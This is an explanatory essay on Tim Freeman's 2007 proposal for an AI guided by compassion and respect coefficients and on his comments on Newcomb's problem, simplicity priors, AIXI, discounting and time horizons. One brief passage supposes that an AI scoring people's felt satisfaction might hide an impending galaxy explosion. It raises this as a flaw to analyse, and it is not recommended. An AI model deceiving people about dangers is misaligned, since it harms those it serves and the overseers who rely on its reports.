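# Tim Freeman and the early LessWrong discussions of decision theory

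## Who Tim Freeman is and what he wrote on the subject

Tim Freeman wrote "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence", a formal proposal for a well-behaved artificial intelligence that he put online in 2007. A commenter of the same name took part in the online discussions from which the website LessWrong developed its work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Those discussions began on Overcoming Bias, a blog where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posted, and continued on LessWrong after it opened in early 2009. Within months they produced two new theories of rational choice, timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory. Freeman's known contributions to the discussions are two comments, one on a well-known puzzle about a predictor and the other on how an agent should treat the distant future and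 enormous stakes.

### The proposal and the SL4 mailing list

Freeman discussed his proposal on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. The AI would infer what people want from their past behavior, then act on a weighted average of their utilities, which are numbers expressing how good an outcome is for each person. He wrote code to go with his paper on the proposal. Wei Dai, who would propose updateless decision theory two years later, raised two objections: that the AI's reading of a request depends on what the speaker expects the AI to do, which in turn depends on the AI's reading, and that there is no obvious way to add up different people's utilities. Freeman answered both on 21 November 2007 in a post with the subject line *UCaRtMaAI paper* (Freeman 2007). The subject line abbreviates the paper's title, which he called horrible.

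Freeman had also told the list that the text needed revision and that nobody had yet understood it without a personal explanation. He repeated the warning in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (Freeman, 2007), his 9 December reply to a reader who did not see why compassion and respect had to be separate. Two days later a blogger, Peter (2007), gave the paper a mostly favourable review in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*. Peter thought the paper clarified many of the problems of living alongside a superhuman AI and came close to what people would need if computing power were unlimited. He objected that Freeman had favoured present human intuitions about subgoals when he could have trusted the AI to reason from people's primary goals to good subgoals.

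### The comments

The LessWrong profile Tim_Freeman shows no posts and five undated comments. Two are about decision theory, but none of the five is about counterfactual mugging, timeless decision theory or updateless decision theory. Five comments on one profile are weak evidence about what he may have written elsewhere. A newer account is also named Tim Freeman, but there is no evidence that the same person owns it.

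Even the link between the older profile and the Tim Freeman who wrote the 2007 paper is an inference, since the profile gives no address or website. The inference is fairly good, because the name matches, the period probably does, and so does an unusual pair of interests. In his SL4 message, Freeman explained that his AI's utilities have a fixed maximum and pointed to a passage in the paper on Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. One comment on the profile uses "Pascal's Mugging", a later, related puzzle, to argue against unbounded utilities.

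The comment on the predictor is the easier of the two to trace. It appears, worded as it is on the profile, in the thread under Yudkowsky's (2008) *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a LessWrong post that later reintroduced the piece, dates it to 31 January 2008, more than a year before LessWrong opened. Freeman's comment comes fairly early in the thread, just after a reader describes an idea he had a few days after reading the post. If the comments are in order of posting, Freeman probably wrote his in 2008, on Overcoming Bias.

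The other comment responds to an unidentified post by Yudkowsky and to one of his replies. It links to a lesswrong.com address, which suggests that it dates from 2009 or later. But the link is weak evidence, because the site's software may have rewritten old links when it imported the Overcoming Bias material.

The remaining three comments don't directly concern decision theory. One provides a free copy of a psychology paper, and another answers a trolley problem, the thought experiment about killing one person to save five. The third, a short derivation in probability, shows how Freeman liked to argue. He sets out to show that theories that have passed ten tests are, on average, more likely to predict correctly than theories in general. By Bayes' rule, passing the tests multiplies a theory's probability of being right by the probability that a correct theory passes, divided by the probability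 that any given theory passes. The claim therefore holds whenever correct theories pass more often than the average theory.

### Newcomb's problem

Freeman was commenting on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. In Yudkowsky's version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you and leaves. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Omega has played this game 100 times before and has predicted correctly every time.

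| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more. Among people who have played, however, those who took one box are a thousand times richer. Both observations are correct, and the dispute is over which should guide the choice.

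Decision theorists usually compare acts by their expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For simplicity, a dollar here counts as one unit of utility. The rule doesn't specify which probabilities to use, and two theories differ on this.

Evidential decision theory is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers use the probability of each outcome given that they perform the act. Hendrik Boom, a reader who commented under Yudkowsky's post, took Omega's 100 successes as the only evidence and put the chance of another correct prediction at about 99%. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives 101/102, which is just over 99%.) On that figure the two acts compare as follows:

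- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the evidential theorist takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far worse. If Omega predicts one-boxers and two-boxers equally well, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

That figure assumes that Omega is equally reliable for one-boxers and two-boxers. Toby Bartels, another commenter, imagined an Omega that simply predicts one box for everybody. If 70% of people take one box, this Omega is right 70% of the time, but every two-boxer gets $1,001,000. The evidential theorist cares about how much the prediction varies with the choice. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicted one box given that you take one, and *b* the probability that it predicted one box given that you take both. Taking one box is then worth *a* × $1,000,000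 and taking both is worth *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever *a* − *b* exceeds 0.001. In Yudkowsky's version, Omega's record includes both one-boxers and two-boxers, all correctly predicted, so it can't be predicting one box for everybody.

Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Omega has already gone, and nothing you do now can fill or empty box B, so your probability *q* that it is full is the same whichever act you consider. Taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is more for every value of *q*, so the causal theorist takes both.

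According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, philosophers first devised causal decision theory to justify two-boxing. Yudkowsky described two-boxing in 2008 as the dominant consensus of modern decision theory. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a philosophical paper that argues against it, concedes that many and perhaps most philosophers who have considered the question see two-boxing as the only rational option, despite the "bad news" that comes with it.

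The obvious taunt for a two-boxer is to ask why he isn't rich if he is so rational. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher James Joyce's reply in *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, says that she is the type who takes the money and that the predictor knew it, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She may well wish she had been the other type, who faces a full box, but it does not follow that leaving the $1,000 behind would have been sensible for either type. Causal theorists also accept that if you can bind yourself to one-boxing before Omega examines you, you should, because your commitment then causes the million to be there.

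Yudkowsky found this unsatisfying. He argued that Omega pays people according to what they choose, regardless of how they reach the choice, so the only thing Rachel envies about the one-boxer is a decision she could have made too. He thought a decision rule that predictably leaves its followers poorer is a bad rule, however reasonable it looks. He rightly admitted that this was not a conclusive argument against causal decision theory, since Rachel can still insist that her options were worse from the start.

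Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, instead trace the trouble to the story itself. They analyse the problem with Bayes nets, diagrams that show which uncertain quantities depend on which others, and find that the two recommendations assume different nets connecting your choice with Omega's prediction. On this account, the one-boxer and the two-boxer are solving different problems, and the wording of the puzzle allows both. What you should do then depends on how you believe the prediction works. Freeman's comment takes up a question of this kind, whether a rational agent would believe in the predictor at all.

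### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

Freeman's doubt relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how complicated a hypothesis is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a description is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. The record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern that would allow a program to be much shorter than the record itself.

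A simplicity prior uses this measure to set the probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses before it has seen any evidence. Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so a hypothesis of complexity K gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K). A hypothesis that is 10 bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable, and one that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable.

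Evidence can reverse the order of two hypotheses, because the agent multiplies their starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what it then observed. Suppose the longer hypothesis starts 20 bits behind the shorter one, and each new observation is twice as probable under the longer one. After 20 such observations the two are equally probable, and after 30 the longer one leads by about a thousand to one. But if both hypotheses give the observations the same probability, the odds never change, however long the agent watches.

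The method has two limits when applied to a story about an alien. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people estimate it, often by intuition. The exact value also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for very long descriptions but can change which of two hypotheses counts as simpler when they are only a few bits apart.

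Freeman had used ideas of this sort in the 2007 proposal, in which the AI considers many explanations of human behaviour at once. He gave each explanation a starting probability using the "speed prior", a related rule that also penalises slow programs.

### The order of events

When Yudkowsky published the Newcomb post he already had a theory of his own that told its followers to take one box. He wrote that setting it out properly would take a small book, and that he had shelved it. Readers of January 2008, Freeman perhaps among them, were therefore arguing about the puzzle without the theory. It reached them about a year and a half later, by which time LessWrong had opened and another puzzle was in circulation: counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for money after a lost coin toss and would have paid you after a won one only if you are someone who pays. The LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's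 post lists later posts that link to it, and their dates, together with those of the SL4 message and the original post, give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2007 | Freeman answers Wei Dai's objections on SL4 |
| 31 January 2008 | Yudkowsky publishes "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality" |
| 23 February 2009 | "About Less Wrong" introduces the new site |
| 19 March 2009 | "Counterfactual Mugging" |
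| 20 July 2009 | "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve" |
| By 16 August 2009 | "Towards a New Decision Theory", Wei Dai's first post on the updateless approach |
| 19 August 2009 | "Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory" |

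## Freeman's doubt about the predictor in Newcomb's problem

Freeman thought you should take only box B, but he also thought a rational agent would never believe the story that makes the choice puzzling. The comment on his profile, Tim_Freeman, breaks off before his recommendation, so anyone who reads only the profile could take him for a two-boxer. The full text is in the thread under *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and the argument runs as follows:

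1. A rational agent starts out convinced that the story about an alien who knows its decision in advance is false.
2. The story has a very large Kolmogorov complexity (its shortest full description is very long), because it needs some mechanism by which the alien can "extrapolate the contents of minds".
3. Other explanations are simpler. The boxes could be a stage magic trick, or even an exception to the usual laws of physics. Freeman would prefer these explanations even if he had seen the alien land a million times and the contents had matched the choice every time.
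4. Once "we've done enough experiments", the agent has to accept that the boxes are an exception to the usual laws. The revised laws make it clear that one should choose just one box.

He concluded that the agent chooses correctly, but only because "there's no way to get it to believe the backstory". He gave no figures for the complexities and didn't say which experiments would rule out a trick.

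### An example in bits

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Freeman. Suppose it takes 300 bits to describe a working predictor and 200 bits to describe a trick that changes the contents of box B after you choose. Under a simplicity prior, the trick starts out 2^100 (about 10^30) times more probable. Under both hypotheses the contents match the choice every time, so Omega's 100 successes have a probability of 1 either way. The odds therefore stay at 2^100 to 1 in favor of the trick, and a million more successes would not change them.

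Repeated successes count against lucky guessing. If Omega fills the box by tossing a coin, each match has a probability of one half, so 100 matches add a 100-bit penalty to this hypothesis. Suppose luck takes 150 bits to describe. It starts 50 bits ahead of the trick and ends 50 bits behind it, though still 50 bits ahead of prediction. Luck and prediction are level after 150 successes. Enough successes therefore make luck much less likely than either alternative, but they can't distinguish a trick from a prediction.

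A record of box B's contents made before the choice would distinguish prediction from a trick. A witness could look inside the box, write down what is there, and lock the note away until the player has chosen. The note will match the choice if Omega predicts, but should match only about half the time if somebody switches the contents afterwards, so each match doubles the odds in favour of prediction. A hundred matches would make prediction as likely as the trick, and 120 would make it about a million times as likely. A cleverer trick might fool the witness too, but each safeguard it has to evade makes it longer to describe. Yudkowsky mentions no such check in his story, where the earlier players learned what was in box B only after choosing.

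The note doesn't help rule out backward causation, in which a choice fixes what was in the box earlier. This is one form Freeman's exception to physical law could take. Another commenter in the thread thought 100 successes out of 100 made backward causation very likely, and would have taken one box for that reason. To test for it, the player can let a quantum event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, decide between one box and two after the witness has made the note. As far as physicists know, nobody can foresee the result, so a predictor should do no better than chance.

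| Explanation | Does the witness's note match the choice? | Do the final contents match a choice made at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone switches the contents afterwards | About half the time | Yes |
| Omega predicts the choice | Yes | About half the time |
| The choice acts backwards in time | Yes | Yes |

In many versions of the puzzle, Omega leaves box B empty for anyone who randomises, as the commenter JGWeissman pointed out under *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The test still works, because about half of these players will take only box B and find it empty.

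Freeman's "no way" is too strong, unless prediction is so complex that no feasible number of tests could provide enough evidence for it. He may also have underestimated the complexity of the exception to physical law. "Box B is full exactly when the player takes it alone" is a short rule in English, but a law of physics would have to define a player, a box and a choice. A predictor would have to be an elaborate machine, but it could work under the existing laws.

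### What the doubt implies for the choice

Suppose you are a causal decision theorist and give probability *t* to a trick that sets the contents after you choose. If there is no such trick, box B is full with some probability *q* that your choice can't affect. The expected payoffs are:

- One box: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × *q* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *t*) × *q* × $1,000,000

The terms with *q* cancel, so taking one box is better whenever *t* exceeds 0.001. This result doesn't require treating your choice as evidence, because under the trick your choice causes the million to be there. Someone who finds a stage trick far more plausible than a mind-reading alien should therefore take one box.

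An unnamed commenter in the thread described such a trick, in which touching box A vaporises the contents of box B, and trying to open box B vaporises box A and its contents. The commenter thought people could probably build such boxes already, asked what experiment would distinguish them from Omega's, and concluded that the data favoured taking box B.

The threshold is the value of box A divided by the value of a full box B, so it changes with the stakes. If box B might hold $1,000.01, you would need to be 99.999% sure of the trick. Another commenter, who treated the choice as a bet on Omega's record, would have taken both boxes in that case. He objected that Yudkowsky changed the stakes while expecting the same answer. In one of Yudkowsky's variants, an asteroid is heading for Earth, box A holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and box B may hold one that always works. A 10% chance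 of the trick would then be enough to justify leaving box A, whatever the chance that box B is full otherwise.

Some tricks do favour two-boxing. The commenter toto reasoned that in real life a scam would be overwhelmingly more likely than an omniscient predictor, and would have taken both boxes. In toto's scam, the scammer starts with a large crowd, gives each half a different prediction for a two-horse race, drops the half that got the wrong one, and repeats. The people who remain have seen only correct predictions, but the next one is still a guess. This can't explain Omega's record, because a hundred correct calls would need a starting crowd of 2^100 people, and Earth has only about 2^33. Paid confederates posing as players are a better explanation, and if they account for the whole record, you should take both boxes. But if you give confederates a probability of 99.8% and a switch after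 the choice 0.2%, taking one box gives up $1,000 for an expected $2,000.

Doubt about the predictor is more useful before Omega appears than after. *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, puts the odds against such a being at a million to one and considers a being that rewards greed just as likely. It concludes that there is no reason to cultivate a disposition to take one box, which is sensible, since at those odds the disposition is worth about a dollar at most. Its author would also take both boxes if the being did appear, and would admit to having bet wrong. By then the long odds no longer support two-boxing, so the case for it has to rest on the causal argument.

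### Winning and the charge of evasion

Yudkowsky also takes one box, but his agent doesn't need Freeman's change of belief. His slogan in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* is "Rational agents should WIN". He proposes to start with the agents who leave with the most money, work out what sort of agents they are, and let that determine what counts as reasonable. The causal theorist objects that a one-boxer must believe the choice affects a box Omega has already filled or left empty, which is impossible. Yudkowsky answers that he can "just… take only box B" without believing this.

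Freeman's agent can't say that. It takes one box because it has come to think that a trick or a strange law links its choice to the contents. If it becomes convinced that Omega simply predicted well, Freeman's argument no longer supports either choice, whereas Yudkowsky's still supports taking one box. Decision theorists disagree about that case, and Freeman's comment reaches the popular answer without addressing it.

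Nobody replied directly to Freeman in the LessWrong copy of the thread, but several commenters answered similar doubts. Psychohistorian3 held that Omega's foreknowledge is a premise, so there is no point in arguing about it even if it is impossible. The commenter ata wrote that if you accept the premises you should take one box, and if you don't, it makes no sense to answer either way. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined a rival called Upsilon that pays only those who would take both of Omega's boxes. Vladimir_Nesov's reply made the most useful distinction: the thought experiment has no Upsilons, so you needn't worry about them there, but in real life no one can guarantee their absence, so the worry is fair.

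Freeman's stage magician can be treated the same way. If the puzzle stipulates that Omega predicts, replacing the prediction with a trick changes the puzzle, much as adding friction changes a physics exercise about frictionless pulleys. But Yudkowsky's version leaves room for some doubt because, as toto noted, its players have only Omega's record to go on, while the usual version makes Omega truly omniscient. It is reasonable to ask what an agent should conclude from such a record, and Freeman answered that question.

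### Could an ideal agent come to believe in Omega?

The next commenter went further than Freeman, arguing that no rational choice is possible if both Omega and the player are computable. The commenter reasoned that Omega has to simulate the player, so its Kolmogorov complexity must be greater than the player's, but a rational player has to simulate Omega, so the player's must be greater than Omega's. The commenter applied this to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The commenter claimed that AIXI could never guess the program behind Omega, because that program is more complex than AIXI itself.

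Two replies in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* refute this. Skepsci pointed out that AIXI is not computable, so it has no Kolmogorov complexity to compare, and that a simple program can simulate a more complex one. A short program can even run every possible program on every input, given enough time. ArisKatsaris added that you don't need to simulate a hungry tiger to stay away from it. Skepsci's correction also applies to Freeman's second step, because a predictor's description doesn't have to include the minds it predicts, since it can examine them in the world. It needs a way to read them and run them forward, which may still take many bits, though far fewer than a mind.

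LessWrong readers later argued at length about whether AIXI would win the million. One reader imagined that AIXI first watches Omega play against 1,000 other agents and predict at least 999 of them correctly, with the boxes filled beforehand and in view the whole time. This reader thought AIXI would settle on an ordinary explanation, in which the same facts about each player determine both the prediction and the choice, and Omega works out AIXI's move from the formula that defines AIXI. The money would then already be in the box or not, so AIXI would take both boxes. Omega would foresee this, and AIXI would get $1,000.

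The opponent pointed out that, in the formula, each program AIXI considers receives AIXI's future actions as input from the start. A program can therefore look up the coming action and fill the box to match, as long as AIXI sees no sign of the contents before acting, which it won't because the box is opaque. If AIXI came to believe in such a program, it would take one box. The first reader replied that the program needs a special rule for AIXI, since Omega predicts everybody else by ordinary means, and that this rule makes the program longer. The opponent estimated the added length at under a hundred bits and thought AIXI could learn the rule by playing many times, sometimes wanting the money and sometimes not.

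More games would favor the special rule over the ordinary explanation only if the ordinary explanation sometimes failed, because the relative odds of two hypotheses don't change when both fit perfectly. The ordinary explanation might well fail when AIXI's choice is hard to predict, since AIXI considers only computable programs, and no computable program can predict everything an uncomputable agent like AIXI will do. The dispute therefore depends on how predictable AIXI's choices are and how many bits the special rule needs, neither of which the readers established.

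Their disagreement supports half of what Freeman said. On both accounts, AIXI takes one box only if it believes that its action determines the contents, much as Freeman's agent does after revising its physics. But Freeman also said that nothing could lead such an agent to believe the backstory, and the 1,000 games with the boxes in view are the kind of evidence that could.

### Human players and readable programs

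Freeman's objection is most convincing when the player is human and the story doesn't explain how Omega can predict the player's choice. Calling Omega a superintelligence doesn't explain it. The commenter Polaris thought predicting a person in such detail sounded much harder than travelling through space or teleporting money, and would have risked $1,000 on Omega's powers but not a thousand lives.

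Even with human players, though, the evidential case for taking one box doesn't need a perfect predictor. A commenter called answer gave the example of a psychologist who is right 75% of the time. People predict each other about that well every day, so the hypothesis has a short description. A perfect record of 100 successes counts against it by about 42 bits, compared with 100 bits for luck and about 1.5 for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In the illustration above, the psychologist hypothesis would still be more probable than the 200-bit trick if it could be described in 158 bits or fewer. PeterisP suggested that a perfect record would also be easier to explain if Omega offered the game only to people it can predict with near certainty.

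Some people are easy to predict. Yudkowsky remarked in the thread that if you claim every rational being obviously ought to take two boxes, you can't also claim that nobody could predict you will. If Omega asked philosophers which decision theory they held and filled the box accordingly, it might be right very often without reading any minds.

It is harder to forecast exactly what an undecided person will choose. A commenter on *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, noted that the predictor only has to calculate the probabilities of your choices. The commenter also jokingly objected that learning the state of your brain might violate the no-cloning theorem, the result that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. If a prediction depends on that much detail, Freeman's doubt is reasonable.

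It fails for an ordinary deterministic program whose source code the predictor can read. The predictor can run the player's code on the same input and see what it outputs, which takes only a line or two of code. No stage trick is simpler than that, so the backstory is the simplest explanation available, and the player can check the method by watching it work on other programs. But a program that consults a physical source of randomness can't be predicted with certainty. And, as skepsci noted, if the player's code simulates the predictor while the predictor simulates the player, neither simulation ever halts.

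A program that reasons causally then no longer has a trick or strange law as a reason to take one box. It correctly treats the contents as fixed, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Yudkowsky argued in the post that such an AI would rewrite itself to take one box if it considered in advance that it might face the problem, since access to its own source code makes commitment easy. But it would have to do so before Omega read the code.

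## Time horizons and unbounded utilities in Freeman's AI proposal

A predictor and a player that simulate each other never finish, and Wei Dai suspected a similar loop in Freeman's 2007 proposal, whose AI has to understand people who are trying to anticipate it. The AI chooses in five steps:

1. It watches how people behave and generates many explanations of everyone's behaviour at once. Each explanation covers what people believe, what they want and how their minds work.
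2. It gives each explanation a starting probability under the speed prior, which favours short and fast programs, so the simplest explanations that fit the behaviour carry most of the weight.
3. From these explanations it estimates each person's utility in any situation it might bring about, as a whole number from 0 to a fixed maximum such as 1023.
4. It combines these numbers into a utility of its own, multiplying people's gains by a compassion coefficient and their losses by a respect coefficient.
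5. It searches for the best plan up to a time horizon, the date after which it stops counting utility.

In his answer to Wei Dai on the SL4 mailing list, Freeman explained how the AI infers what people want. He discussed the coefficients and the horizon in his later reply to Joshua Fox, who had asked why compassion and respect were separate.

### What a request for an apple means

Wei Dai asked how the AI would know what a person wants when he says "please get an apple for me". The AI could pick an apple or buy one from any of many shops. The speaker chose those words because of what he expected the AI to do. The AI's action depends on what it infers about his expectations, which in turn depend on how the AI acts.

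Freeman replied that the cycle repeats fewer times than Wei Dai thought. Each explanation includes an account of how the person's state of mind determines his beliefs, including what he thinks the AI will do. Any further reflection happens inside that account, and the preference for simple explanations keeps it from going on forever. The AI's choice of shop would depend on how the speaker and everyone else had behaved before, and Freeman said he didn't have the brainpower to run the algorithm himself.

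The procedure gives a definite result, though it may not be the one the speaker had in mind. Suppose a man has noticed that the AI always brings twice what he asks for, so he asks for one apple because he wants two. The AI will probably prefer the shorter explanation, that he wants one apple, until he does something that doesn't fit it well, such as eating both apples every time.

### A common scale

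Wei Dai's other objection was that behaviour doesn't fix the size of a person's utilities. If you double all of someone's utilities, or add 100 to each, he makes the same choices. An AI that knows only people's choices can't tell whether his 50 is more or less than your 80, so it has no obvious way to average the two.

Freeman's answer relied on the fixed range, which has an upper limit of 1023. If a person's utilities run from 0 to 600, doubling them would take some past that limit, and the explanation would break and contribute nothing to the result. Once everyone's utilities lie between the same limits, a weighted average is simple arithmetic. Freeman added that people compare utilities all the time. For example, nearly everyone would agree that his wish to stay alive tomorrow outweighs Wei Dai's wish to eat dinner. He argued that if people can make such comparisons, there must be an algorithm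 for making them, by the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a program can carry out any procedure a person can).

Perhaps some algorithm is necessary, but it need not be this one. Utilities from 0 to 500 and from 0 to 1000 can describe the same behaviour, and both fit the range, but the person counts for twice as much if the AI adopts the larger numbers. The speed prior has to determine which numbers the AI uses, and it depends on program length and speed, which have nothing to do with how much somebody cares.

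### Compassion and respect

Fox thought one set of weights would be enough, since helping people and not hurting them both require the AI to share their utilities. Freeman replied that an AI with equal coefficients would behave like Robin Hood. If a coat's owner would lose 50 units of utility by giving it up and a colder stranger would gain 51, the AI would take the coat. Freeman's own examples of what it might transfer were money and internal organs. He expected well-informed people who had higher status than their neighbours to want to get rid of such an AI, and he wanted to avoid that conflict.

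Freeman therefore set respect well above compassion. If respect is ten times as high, the AI takes the coat only if the stranger gains more than 500 units. At that ratio, the AI also would not kill a healthy man to save eight people with his organs, assuming that each death is an equal loss of utility, but at a ratio of 7 it would.

If the ratio of respect to compassion is too high, the AI does almost nothing, because most actions harm somebody slightly. Freeman pointed out that his own metabolism was using oxygen that others could have had. An AI that had a similar metabolism and respect but no compassion would probably kill itself to avoid doing this harm.

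Freeman used violent crime to find the upper limit for the ratio of respect to compassion. Stopping an assault helps the victim and harms the attacker, who loses whatever he would have gained from it. The AI intervenes only if the victim's loss, divided by the attacker's gain, exceeds the ratio. Freeman wanted the highest ratio at which the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime. He guessed about 10, and suggested showing the AI videos of violent crimes and having it estimate the utilities for victim and attacker.

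Any such rule needs a baseline for measuring harm, and Freeman doesn't state one explicitly in his message to Fox. The baseline makes no difference when the coefficients are equal, since moving it changes every plan's total by the same amount, but it can reverse a decision when their ratio is 10. For example, a woman might have 500 units today, 300 if the AI did nothing, and 400 under its plan. The plan counts as a loss of 1,000 if the baseline is what she has today, because her loss of 100 units is multiplied by 10, but as a gain of 100 if the baseline is what she would have if the AI did nothing.

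Freeman's examples are consistent with comparing outcomes to what would happen without the AI. The attacker counts as harmed because he would otherwise have got away with the attack, and the AI that kills itself to save oxygen compares the world with one that doesn't contain it. Freeman also hoped that the vast majority of people would be no worse off if somebody built the AI and it worked as designed.

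Respect also fixes a problem with the common scale. In a later LessWrong discussion of utilities that run from 0 to 1, a commenter imagined Alice, who wants a cookie so badly that her utility is only 0.1 if she lives without one and 0.05 if she dies. Bob dislikes her, and his utility is 0.8 if she lives and 0.9 if she dies. When there are no cookies, an AI that adds their utilities gets 0.9 for letting Alice live and 0.95 for killing her. If losses count ten times as much as gains, Alice's loss of 0.05 counts as 0.5, which outweighs Bob's gain of 0.1, so the AI lets her live.

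The blogger Peter thought Freeman relied too much on present-day intuitions, and gave the example of whether the AI pays the grocer. He argued that if property rights still serve people well once a powerful AI exists, the AI should discover this from what people want. If they don't, he saw no reason to reject a better arrangement the AI finds, provided other checks on the AI show no flaws. But he also said he found no clear explanation in the paper of how the AI infers utilities from behaviour. That is a good reason to keep the extra weight on harm, because a ratio of 10 gives the grocer some protection even if the AI underestimates his loss severalfold.

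### Discounting and the time horizon

Fox also suggested replacing the horizon with exponential discounting, under which utility counts for a fixed percentage less with each year of delay. Freeman agreed that this would fix the odd behaviour Fox had listed, but thought it would cause other problems. Suppose the AI discounts by 10% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year, and a unit of utility always costs a dollar. A hundred dollars buys 100 units now. If the AI waits a year, the money grows to $120 and buys 120 units, which count as 108 after discounting. If it waits ten years, the discounted total is about 216. The AI therefore keeps postponing everything, which the people it is supposed to serve might not like.

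The cap on utility would eventually end the delay, because no amount of money can raise anyone's utility above the maximum. Freeman also didn't know how to bound the AI's search without a finite horizon, and the cap helps with this too. If each year's utility has a cap and the discount is 10% a year, everything after year 200 carries less than a billionth of the total weight. The AI would lose almost nothing by ignoring it, which in practice brings back a horizon. Freeman thought the AI might infer how people discount the future while it inferred their utilities.

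Six weeks after that exchange, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against discount rates*, rejected discounting on moral grounds. He calculated that at 5% a year, saving one person from torture today would be worth the torture of 168 people a century later. He was equally critical of time horizons. He wrote that some would-be AI designers can't make their mathematics work for an infinite future, so they build an AI whose planning stops after a thousand years. Such an AI would accept a plan that made the galaxy explode, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later.

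Freeman's three-point comment replies to this post. He argues that a limited time horizon works better than Yudkowsky says, that unbounded utility works worse, and that ad hominem argument is a fallacy. The comment ends with a link to the 2007 paper, which he calls his own proposed solution, so the Tim_Freeman profile belongs to the paper's author.

Freeman accused Yudkowsky of ad hominem for remarking that most such designers think for ten seconds and then propose a trick fit for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. He correctly replied that a proposal's merit doesn't depend on who made it or how long it took them, and recommended the list of fallacies in Schopenhauer's *The Art of Controversy*. But Yudkowsky had also given an argument, and Freeman still needed to address the exploding galaxy.

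### The explosion in year 1,001

Freeman answered that people don't want to live in a galaxy that will explode in a year. An AI that tries to give people what they want for the next 1,000 years, and counts nothing after that, will therefore still make sure that the galaxy doesn't explode a year later.

This works because the AI's goal refers to human wants, and people want things that come after the horizon. AIXI, which Yudkowsky named in the thread as one of his targets, has no such reason to prevent the explosion. It adds up the rewards it receives until its horizon, and a later disaster doesn't reduce them.

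Suppose, however, that the AI hides the danger and everybody in year 1,000 is content. If the AI scores how satisfied people feel, hiding the explosion scores as well as preventing it and may be easier. If it scores whether people have what they want, deceiving them doesn't raise the score, because the galaxy is still about to explode. Freeman's procedure estimates beliefs and goals separately, which at least lets the AI distinguish wanting to be safe from wanting to feel safe. People pay for medical tests that may bring bad news, which is some evidence that they don't only want to feel safe.

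Indifference is a bigger problem. People in year 1,000 have a strong interest in year 1,001, when most of them expect to be alive, but may care very little about year 5,000. Suppose a new source of energy is worth 5 units of utility to each of them but will destroy the galaxy in 4,000 years, and each values the galaxy's survival that far ahead at 1 unit. The AI will use the energy. The people of year 5,000 would object strongly, but the AI doesn't count their utilities. Freeman's argument therefore extends protection by about a human lifetime, and beyond that only to the extent that the last people counted care about their descendants. It refutes Yudkowsky's example as he stated it, but doesn't resolve his worry about the distant future.

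The horizon also has to be a fixed date. If it were always 1,000 years ahead, the AI in 2100 would take into account a century that it had ignored in 2000, and might have to undo its earlier plans. In the post, Yudkowsky raised this objection to every form of discounting except exponential discounting. A fixed date avoids the problem, but the AI considers less and less of the future as the date approaches.

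### 3^^^^3 and Pascal's mugging

Freeman's point about unbounded utility, meaning a utility function with no upper limit, uses a number written in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation. Each additional arrow repeats the operation before it:

| Expression | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3^^3 | 3^(3^3), or 3^27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3^^^3 | 3^^(3^^3) | A tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes |
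| 3^^^^3 | 3^^^(3^^^3) | See below |

A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits. The number 3^^^^3 is the last entry in a list that starts with 3, where each later entry is a tower of threes whose height is the previous entry. The second entry is 7,625,597,484,987, the third is 3^^^3, and the list has 3^^^3 entries in total.

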